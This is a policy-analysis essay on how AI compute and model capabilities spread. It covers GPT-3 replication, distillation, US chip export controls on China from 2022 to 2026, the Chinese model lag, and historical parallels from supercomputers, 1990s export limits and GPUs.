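GPT-3 is an older case in which outsiders knew most of the method but still took a long time to reproduce the model. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, covers nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven of them were "GPT-3-like", meaning similar in design and purpose, roughly as capable or more so, and trained with 10²³ FLOP or more.

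OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful deliberate replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3. That gap probably overstates the difficulty, because companies that could have copied GPT-3 mostly chose to build variations on it. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models built before OPT-175B came out.

Compute was the main obstacle, followed by engineering talent. Cottier estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 81. Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the important ideas were public. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, state lab or very small company had publicly built such a model on its own in those two years.

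DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, and seem to have been held up mainly by not realising how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. Cottier's best guess is that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken another six months, with a range of 1 to 18, for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. News of GPT-3 was enough to prompt companies with chips to act, but smaller groups needed donated compute, which Cottier ranks second among the things that sped up the spread, after publicity and ahead of open-source training software.

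Cottier's cost estimates also show where Meta's savings came from.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The GPT-3 figures are very uncertain, and other estimates put the cost of the final run as low as $4.6 million. Still, by Cottier's numbers, Meta's run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, and Meta's Nvidia A100 chips were up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used. Better hardware could explain most of the saving. Meta also used over two-thirds of its compute outside the final run, even though it was copying a published design.

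### Are chips and distillation substitutes or complements?

Being able to copy the leader makes extra chips less useful to a follower if chips and borrowed knowledge are substitutes, and more useful if they are complements. The simple lag formula treats them as neither, because in it distillation multiplies what the follower's compute achieves. Tripling the follower's chips therefore shortens the lag by about seven months with or without distillation.

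A developer that knows which method worked best can copy it, so it needs fewer chips for experiments. Extra chips can also make up for missing expertise. Cottier estimated that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a team with about four experienced people could have done it, because it could afford more failed runs and less efficient training.

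Knowledge and chips are complements when a method works better in larger training runs. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The same applies to distillation if larger student models learn more from a teacher model. The R1 results are consistent with that idea but don't prove it, because larger models also do better without distillation.

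Distillation seems to substitute for chips when a follower wants a narrow or older skill, and to complement them when it wants to match the leader's full range of capabilities. A small model can learn to solve MATH problems from a few billion tokens of a stronger model's output. Broad capability also requires a large pretrained model and extensive reinforcement learning, and a follower that gets its chips late will be late with both. This judgement rests on a few cases, since nobody has measured the effect of extra chips on followers with and without access to a leader's outputs.

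In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and blames both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States, through channels such as distillation and smuggled chips. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, which depends on catch-up time. Distillation would help a follower less and less as it approached the leader's best model.

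## What happened as China's access to chips was cut, loosened and cut again?

The United States has cut, loosened and again cut China's legal access to advanced chips since 2022, but Chinese models' lag behind American ones has not clearly grown or shrunk in response. One reason is that Chinese developers' supply of chips changed less than the rules did. They bought weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with each rule, rented better ones abroad, obtained some restricted ones anyway and used more chips made in China.

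These years are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on chip diffusion, in which outside events, rather than researchers, change one factor. If limited access to chips causes China's lag in AI, the lag should grow after a cut and shrink after a loosening, once there has been time to train new models.

### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. The rule applied to chips that had both high computing power and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower connections. The H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

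A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules so that connection speed no longer decided whether a chip needed a licence. Nvidia then reduced computing speed instead. Its next chip for China, the H20, does about 15 per cent as many operations per second as an H100, but has faster memory. Running a finished model, or inference, depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 is much better suited to inference than to training. DeepSeek-V3's 57-day training run would have taken over a year on the same number of H20s, if they had spent the same share of their time calculating.

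Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS restated this on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

The broadest rule of the period, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), had little direct effect. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it came out in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

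The Trump administration also changed course on individual chips. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, and in July it said it would grant those licences. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. BIS, which had presumed it would refuse such applications, agreed to consider each one on its merits.

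The conditions were strict. According to the Federal Register, sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, so China could get at most a third of the H200s sold in the two countries combined. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the H200s that reached China, but the loosening was clearly smaller in practice than on paper. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Nvidia stopped shipping the chip to China despite holding some US licences. Beijing was also urging companies to buy Chinese chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong.

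| Date | Change | Effect on China's legal access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the A100 and H100 | Cut, but Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 instead |
| November 2023 | Licences for the A800 and H800, and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Cut, but Nvidia sells the H20 instead |
| January–May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule published, then abandoned | Little or none |
| April–July 2025 | Licences for the H20, which the government then agrees to grant | Cut, then loosened |
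| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Loosened, but with uncertain deliveries |
| November 2026 | Licences for large overseas data centres with Chinese customers | Cut |

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips that they couldn't buy. US congressman Michael Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, and the House passed his bill to extend the controls to it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) connects the new rule on indirect access to pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese customers. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

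The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A company counts as based there if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, are there. The provision applies wherever the data centre is. The bureau will judge each licence application on its merits. The provision exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show users of an online shop or social network.

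The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the exact threshold in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for

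990 × 16 = 15,840

and the threshold is about 760 H100s. It takes far fewer of Nvidia's newest chips to reach it. Data centres that operate as one over a network count together.

The 2,048-H800 cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 would be about 2.7 times the threshold. A developer just under the threshold could still repeat that training run in about five months. But V3 came out in December 2024, and a developer competing with the leaders in 2026 also needs chips for experiments and reinforcement learning. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any rented data centre that would matter much for frontier development.

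The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them, or they "face future export restrictions". In early December 2026, no one could know how many licences BIS would grant.

A second provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. US-headquartered companies are exempt if their suppliers file reports. A third provision covers chips that a company designs but has an outside factory make. BIS presumes that advanced chips made this way are restricted AI chips, and factories and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer comes from a country for which a licence is required. The rule also formally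 repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Lenders and suppliers pulled back before the deadline. According to Kok and colleagues, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. If suppliers remain this cautious, China's access to chips could fall further than the rule requires.

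### How much computing do Chinese companies have?

Outsiders can only estimate China's stock of chips, because companies don't publish their holdings and some chips arrived illegally. Kok and colleagues collect estimates from Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives SemiAnalysis's figure for restricted chips.

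| Estimate | Figure | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas computing available to Chinese companies, end of 2026 | About 1 million H100 equivalents | Institute for Progress |
| The same for the end of 2027, without the November rule | 2.8 million H100 equivalents | Institute for Progress |
| Overseas share of Chinese companies' AI computing | Roughly 30% | Hutong Research |
| Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market in 2025 | 55% | Hutong Research |
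| Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts | SemiAnalysis |

If the million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rented abroad are 30 per cent of their total, they have about 3.3 million, of which 2.3 million are in China. This is only a rough guide to scale, because it combines two independent estimates that may define AI computing differently. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing held back can do about as much arithmetic as 600,000 H100s, which is more than half of what Chinese companies rented abroad. Beijing was therefore limiting access on a scale comparable to the cut that Washington made in November.

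SemiAnalysis measures chips by the power they use. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run a little over a million of them. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the figure would be higher in H100 equivalents. Hutong's estimate of 3.3 million may already include restricted chips, so the two figures can't simply be added.

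Some of SemiAnalysis's evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Such a gap can arise because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, so goods that pass through a third country appear only in China's figures. The category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell, but Nanos and colleagues calculate average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit for the shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia, which suggests that many were AI servers. This is good evidence that restricted chips reach China through other countries. It doesn't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt figure, which is based on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

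If the estimate is roughly right, the controls made advanced chips more expensive and harder to get but left China with a large supply. We can therefore compare Chinese companies as they were with the same companies given somewhat more chips, though nobody knows how many more, but we can't compare a China with chips to a China without them.

### The lag from 2023 to 2026

American developers have made every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

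If the leaders tripled their compute every year, a complete freeze on China's compute in October 2022 would have added about 17 months to its lag by July 2026, according to the formula used earlier. The lag did not grow by nearly that much, so either China's compute kept growing or other improvements made up for the loss.

The training compute of China's top language models kept growing, but more slowly than elsewhere. In data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that it had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 for models from other countries. Growing at 2.9 times a year, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level others had already reached, which implies a gap of about 8.4 times (2.9²).

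Export controls can't have started the slowdown in China's growth, though they may have kept growth slow afterwards. The statistical method dates the change in trend to October 2021, a year before the first controls, and an alternative version of the analysis dates it to April 2021.

The compute figures also give a prediction for the lag. When the leader's compute grows by a factor b each year and better methods multiply its effect by g, the lag is

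lag = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(g × b)

With a gap of 8.4, g at 6 and b at 4.8, the lag comes to 7.6 months, close to Epoch AI's average. But the gap was growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year (4.8 ÷ 2.9), which should add almost two months to the lag each year. The lag should therefore have been a little over ten months by July 2026, but Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that month, was a little over four months behind.

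One model is weak evidence of a trend, because a single strong release can change the lag quickly. In the second half of 2025, the best Chinese scores hardly moved. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.3 in July, and Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored between 144.6 and 145.3 by the start of December. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, seven and a half months earlier. The lag then fell to a little over four months with Kimi K3. These shifts don't match changes in the export rules in any obvious way. Scores were flat after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, and each score is uncertain by several points, which could explain part of the later improvement.

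Chips could have had a large effect even though the lag stayed steady, because other changes in the same period may have offset it. American developers spent far more on their own computing, which would have widened the lag even under constant rules. Chinese labs gained experienced researchers and had more published methods to learn from, which would have narrowed it. Distillation would also have narrowed it, and according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), it could undercut chip controls.

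Export controls stop new deliveries but don't remove the chips a company already owns, so any effect is delayed and harder to see. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the United States restricted the H800s used to train it. A researcher who compared the lag before and after November 2023 would have counted V3 under the tighter controls, although DeepSeek trained it on chips from the looser period.

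Officials may also change the rules in response to what Chinese models can do. If they tighten the rules when the lag is unusually small, it is likely to widen afterwards even without the new rule, as it returns towards its average, and the widening would look like the rule's effect.

### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

Kimi K3 could support either side of the argument, depending on how Moonshot trained it. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes the model as approaching leading American systems even though Moonshot has comparatively limited computing. On that account, Kimi K3 shows that a follower can come close to the leaders with good methods and few chips.

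The White House has a different explanation. About a week after the release, Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese firms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a news report on the statement, adds that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese officials and state media presented the accusations as part of an American effort to contain China's open-weight models.

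If Kratsios is right about the chips, Kimi K3 is evidence that followers catch up when they get better hardware. It would also mean that the lag was short because chips had spread further than the rules allowed. If he is also right about distillation, we can't tell how much chips and distillation each contributed without knowing how many chips Moonshot used and how much of Claude's output it trained on. Neither figure is public. The claim about the chips is also qualified by "likely", and using chips in Thailand doesn't prove that Moonshot trained this model on them.

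The law was less clear on renting chips than on buying them. Moonshot's suppliers would have needed a licence to send it the servers, wherever the servers were. Members of Congress had described renting someone else's chips as a gap in the rules. BIS now takes a stricter view of past arrangements, though Morrison Foerster calls some of its assertions on this point contestable.

### Forecasts after the November rule

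Chinese companies expect to slow down. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access to advanced computing, and that "it sets everyone back in China". A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that the company might lower its long-term target for expanding data centres. Both companies have an interest in persuading the American government to ease the restrictions, but they also have reasons not to alarm their shareholders.

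Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The longer interval would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each model were as competitive at release as before, because the lag keeps growing until the next release. If each model came out four months behind, doubling the interval to a year would raise the average lag from seven months to ten.

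Moonshot's estimate is plausible for a company that rents its computing and prefers overseas providers. At the research elasticities of a third to a half suggested earlier, a developer's pace halves only if it loses between three quarters and seven eighths of its research compute. Moonshot may well have that much in foreign data centres, but Chinese companies as a whole have only 30 per cent of their computing overseas. At the same elasticities, losing all of it would slow their research by 11 to 16 per cent.

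The next table shows the effect on the lag, estimated in the same way, if Chinese companies lose all their overseas computing and cannot replace it. The lower figures apply if the leaders' compute grows by a factor of 4.8 a year, and the higher figures apply if it stays constant.

| Case | Computing lost | Addition to the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas access ends now | 30% | 1.3–2.4 months |
| Position at the end of 2027, if capacity in China doubles by then | 38% | 1.7–3.1 months |
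| Position at the end of 2027, if capacity in China does not grow | 55% | 2.8–5.3 months |

The percentages in the last two rows compare China's computing with what it would have had if overseas capacity had grown to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. They probably overstate the loss, because BIS may grant some licences and the exemption for recommender systems protects part of the overseas capacity.

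Adding the first row to the average lag gives 8.3 to 9.4 months. This is close to the forecast of up to nine months that Ahmed reports, although that forecast also allows for the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would be well within the range Epoch AI has observed since 2023, so it wouldn't show that the rule had any effect.

Some delays also began too early for the rule to have caused them. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, and the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. But Z.ai was still training the model in November, so the rule, which took effect on 19 November, can explain only the last part of the delay.

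Comparing Chinese companies with one another would test the effect of chips better than following the national lag. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in data centres in China. Moonshot and MiniMax are more exposed, and might have to rent computing from those rivals. All five have the same government and can read the same research, so if Moonshot and MiniMax fall behind the other three during 2027, chips will be a more convincing explanation than they are for the lag between countries. The comparison would still need to allow for distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and a crackdown on this could affect them more than the others.

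### Would the controls speed up Chinese chips?

Critics of export controls often argue that they will eventually fail because they encourage China to build its own chips. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the restrictions to reduce access in the short term while giving Beijing more reason to develop advanced semiconductors. Kok and colleagues also cite analysts who think the November rule will turn domestic chips from a backup plan into a priority.

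The argument makes economic sense. Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to win customers who can buy or rent something better from Nvidia. If those customers lose that option, the chipmakers get guaranteed sales, money for research and many programmers who have to make their chips work. Chip design and software both improve with use, so a few years of protection could give Chinese companies hardware they would not otherwise have had.

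In the near term, however, production seems to be limited by factory capacity rather than demand. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is operating at 98 per cent of capacity, according to Ho, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Extra demand can raise prices and encourage investment, but it can't quickly increase a full factory's output. Nvidia had 55 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025. If Chinese companies supplied all the rest, they would have to sell about 2.2 times as much to replace Nvidia's share, and their chips are still weaker than Nvidia's best.

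American policy also tries to limit the supply of Chinese chips. The controls have covered chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips since October 2022, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. Controls on finished chips increase demand for domestic ones, but controls on equipment make domestic chips harder to produce. Together they could therefore raise or lower Chinese output, and the effect may change over time.

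Beijing's own policy makes it difficult to say how much of the growth in Chinese chips is due to American controls. China had been seeking self-reliance for years, and in 2026 it held back H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. It would therefore probably have supported its chipmakers even without export controls, though perhaps with less urgency, and private companies might have been less willing to cooperate.

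## What did earlier changes in computing hardware show?

Expensive computing hardware has usually taken about a decade to spread from its first owner to hundreds of others. Hardware that people already owned for another purpose, such as graphics cards for video games, made new research possible within a few years of someone writing suitable software. Wider access did not stop the biggest users from pulling further ahead in either case.

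### Supercomputers

Since June 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. It uses Linpack, a test in which a machine solves a large set of linear equations, and gives speeds in teraflops (10¹² operations per second), petaflops (10¹⁵) or exaflops (10¹⁸). One measure of how quickly computing power spreads is how long the slowest machine on the list takes to match a speed that once earned first place. By then, at least 500 machines can run at that speed.

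Intel's ASCI Red, which the US Department of Energy bought for defence research, was the first machine to pass one teraflop. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives its speed as 1.068 teraflops in June 1997. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005), the slowest machine on its list of the 500 fastest supercomputers ran at 0.850 teraflops in November 2004 and 1.166 in June 2005. It therefore took eight years for every machine on the list to exceed ASCI Red's 1997 speed.

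The petaflop took longer to spread. IBM's Roadrunner reached 1.026 petaflops in June 2008 and was the first system to exceed a petaflop, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*. By June 2019, every machine on the TOP500 list had passed a petaflop (TOP500, 2019). The lag was therefore 11 years, or slightly more if every machine had to match Roadrunner's speed, because the slowest in June 2019 ran at 1.022 petaflops.

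Most of each lag passed before the new speed became common. Six years after ASCI Red, the list had only 59 teraflop machines. Six months later, in November 2003, TOP500 counted 131, and by June 2005 all 500 had reached that speed. Ten years after Roadrunner, there were 272 petaflop machines, and CDRinfo reports that the number rose to 429 in the next six months. Many machines on the list have similar speeds, so a modest general improvement pushes hundreds of them above the same threshold at nearly the same time. Anyone judging the spread of teraflop computing in early 2003 would have thought it much slower than it turned out to be.

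The next table compares the fastest and slowest machines on four lists. The slowest speed for June 2008 comes from TOP500's *Highlights* (2008), and the one for November 2026 comes from a Chinese news report by 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

| List | Fastest machine | Slowest machine | Fastest ÷ slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | 136.8 teraflops | 1.166 teraflops | 117 |
| June 2008 | 1,026 teraflops | 9.0 teraflops | 114 |
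| June 2019 | 148.6 petaflops | 1.022 petaflops | 145 |
| November 2026 | 2,198 petaflops | 2.857 petaflops | 769 |

The slowest machine's speed roughly doubled every year from 2005 to 2008. The lag formula used earlier works here too, with hardware growth in place of better methods. A gap of 114 times and growth of 1.98 times a year give

lag = ln 114 ÷ ln 1.98 = 6.9 years

so at that pace the slowest machine would have reached a petaflop in 2015. It took four years longer because its speed doubled only every 19 months from 2008 to 2019. Since then, it has doubled about every five years. At the latest rate, the slowest machine would reach an exaflop around 2069, 47 years after the first machine did. Nobody should take that as a forecast, but it shows how much the spread has slowed by this measure.

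Turnover has fallen as well. In June 2005, TOP500 (2005) reported that 201 machines on the list six months earlier had become too slow to stay on it. In November 2026, only 27 machines were new to the list, by far the fewest ever, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

One explanation for the lack of new entries on the Top500 list is that new hardware now goes to machines that aren't on it. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the lack of new entries to AI data centres buying up hardware. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* notes that the list covers only machines whose owners submit results.

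The missing machines are much more powerful in total than the ones on the list. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing equals more than 15 million H100s. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), reaches 561 petaflops with 14,400 H100s, or about 39 teraflops each. At that rate, 15 million H100s would run at about 585 exaflops, 30 times the combined speed of all 500 machines on the November list. The true figure is probably lower, because many newer AI chips are relatively slow at the high-precision arithmetic that Linpack requires.

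By the same estimate, five American cloud companies held about 71 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. The recent slowdown near the bottom of the list therefore seems to come more from new computing power going to a few companies than from a general shortage. This concentration can't explain the slower growth between 2008 and 2019, because most of that period came before the rush to buy AI chips. Slower improvement in the chips themselves is a more likely cause.

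The list's combined speed has also become more concentrated in its fastest machines. The top five had about 20 per cent of it in June 2005, 27 per cent in June 2019 and 39 per cent in June 2026.

By June 2019, China had gained broad access to supercomputers, but the United States had more total computing power. China had 219 machines on the TOP500 list, up from 19 in June 2005, while the American total had fallen from 294 to 116. The United States had 38.4 per cent of the list's combined speed, against China's 29.9 per cent, because its average machine was 2.4 times as fast.

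Linpack speed is only a rough guide to what a machine can do, because many scientific programs spend more of their time moving data than Linpack does. On HPCG, a test meant to resemble those programs, China's LineShine, the fastest machine of 2026, runs at 22 petaflops, or 1 per cent of its Linpack speed. Japan's Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's speed on Linpack but nearly three quarters of LineShine's speed on HPCG. Buyers also need software that suits their problem. A laboratory with a teraflop machine in 2005 had the computing power that American weapons researchers had in 1997, but lacked their simulation software.

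### Export limits in the 1990s

The US government tried to keep fast computers from countries such as Russia and China by requiring an export licence for any machine above a certain speed. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure that engineers could calculate from a computer's design without running a test. But ordinary computers kept getting faster, so a fixed limit covered more and more of them.

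*Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, provided much of the basis for the computer export policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. A useful performance limit must be high enough that officials can keep track of the machines above it, and low enough to cover machines that matter for military work.

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, later summarised the study's results. Programs important to national security clustered at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 MTOPS or more. The study concluded that controlling machines below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much, become less and less effective, and damage the credibility of export controls.

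There was therefore little room for a limit that met both conditions, and that room was likely to shrink, because a given weapons calculation needs the same computing power every year while the ordinary machines on sale get faster. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, asked whether any workable limit would remain at the end of the century. It set out the assumptions behind the controls: some important military problems require fast computers, hostile countries have the scientists and military means to use them, and the machines have features that make control possible. If any of these assumptions failed, a licence requirement would achieve little.

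Successive administrations repeatedly raised the limit. The first two figures in the table define a supercomputer, and the others are limits on exports to countries such as Russia and China. The table leaves out some intermediate steps.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Before September 1993 | 195 |
| September 1993 | 2,000 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
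| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold, from 2,000 to 190,000, in a little over eight years, doubling about every 15 months. The last two changes raised it almost sevenfold in 17 months.

The Bush administration justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ordinary commercial servers with up to 32 Intel Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers that year, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. Each processor in a 32-processor machine exactly at the new limit would have had about 5,900 MTOPS, three times the 1993 threshold for an entire supercomputer.

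Buyers could also combine small computers. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defines a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers. A limit on single machines can't stop a buyer from purchasing many slower ones and connecting them, though they would then need people who can write programs for a cluster.

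GAO was sceptical of the case for relaxing the rules. In testimony on its 1998 review, *Export Controls*, GAO reported that American manufacturers knew of no sales to Russia, China, India or similar countries that they had lost to foreign competitors. Those three countries had built fast computers of their own, but GAO believed that their capabilities were limited. It concluded that the three countries couldn't freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

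GAO examined who else was selling such machines, while the Stanford researchers also examined how many machines officials could track. A country with no legal foreign supplier may still get computers through intermediaries. Evidence on this was poor because, although exporters had to keep records of every sale above 2,000 MTOPS, GAO found that the information reaching the government was incomplete.

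In later reviews, GAO accepted that technology was changing but still criticised how the government set its limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) notes that the president's report described the growing importance of clusters but did not consider every military use of computers at the new speeds. This objection has some force, because a limit that is hard to enforce may still delay some buyers, so raising it could do harm.

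These reviews show that the cheapest and most common processors, which were not designed for supercomputing, determined how long a given limit remained practical. The reviews do not establish how much military capability other countries gained from faster computers.

The American rule of November 2026 on rented AI chips covers clusters, but it also sets a fixed limit on processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. If AI chips doubled in speed every two years, a cluster of 24 new chips would exceed the limit after a decade. Officials would then have to raise the limit or start licensing very small data centres.

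### Graphics chips and deep learning

GPUs began as chips for drawing video-game images. They do many simple calculations at once, which also suits neural networks, but early users had to write their calculations as graphics operations. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for general calculations in a language close to ordinary C. Gamers had already created a mass market for the cards, so a university group could experiment with them cheaply.

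In *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a GPU to train a four-layer network with 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. They also made sparse coding, a method that describes each input as a combination of a few learned patterns, 5 to 16 times as fast. To do this, they had to develop a new algorithm whose steps could run in parallel.

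Faster training also changed which experiments were practical. Raina and colleagues explain that existing algorithms were too slow for large-scale work, so researchers had to use smaller models. A group that waits weeks for a result can try perhaps a dozen ideas a year, while one that waits a day can try hundreds. This is an unusually clear example of the first link of the chain, in which more computing shortens development cycles.

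The breakthrough that made GPUs standard came three years later. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network now called AlexNet on two gaming GPUs in five to six days. They entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses all missed the right answer for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. Within two years, nearly all the leading entrants were using GPUs.

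Researchers had been waiting for more data and better training methods as well as faster hardware. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, fewer than the network that Raina and colleagues had trained in 2009, though it needed more computing than this comparison suggests because it used many of its parameters repeatedly on each image. But the gaming cards of 2009 were perhaps half as fast as those used to train AlexNet in Toronto, so a group with several of them could plausibly have trained something similar in a few weeks. The group would have struggled to get more than a million labelled photographs, which ImageNet was only beginning to provide. It would also have lacked dropout, a technique from Hinton's group that stops a network from relying too heavily on the details of its training examples.

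The five-year delay between CUDA and AlexNet was therefore mostly due to software, data and ideas. The period also looks like a small compute overhang, since the chips were already on sale and progress was rapid once researchers learned to use them well.

A large company could do similar work without GPUs, but it cost far more. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* describes a 2012 project that ran a neural network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores and greatly improved on earlier results. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (COTS means commercial off-the-shelf) distinguishes between "scaling out" to many machines, as Google did, and "scaling up" by using GPUs to do more arithmetic on each machine. The paper describes a system that combined the two to train a billion-parameter network, about the same size as Google's, on three machines.

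At first, GPUs helped small groups with good ideas compete with companies that owned far more computers, but this advantage was hard to keep. Google could buy GPUs as easily as any university could, and in March 2013, months after the competition, it bought the Toronto researchers' start-up.

### The compute divide in research

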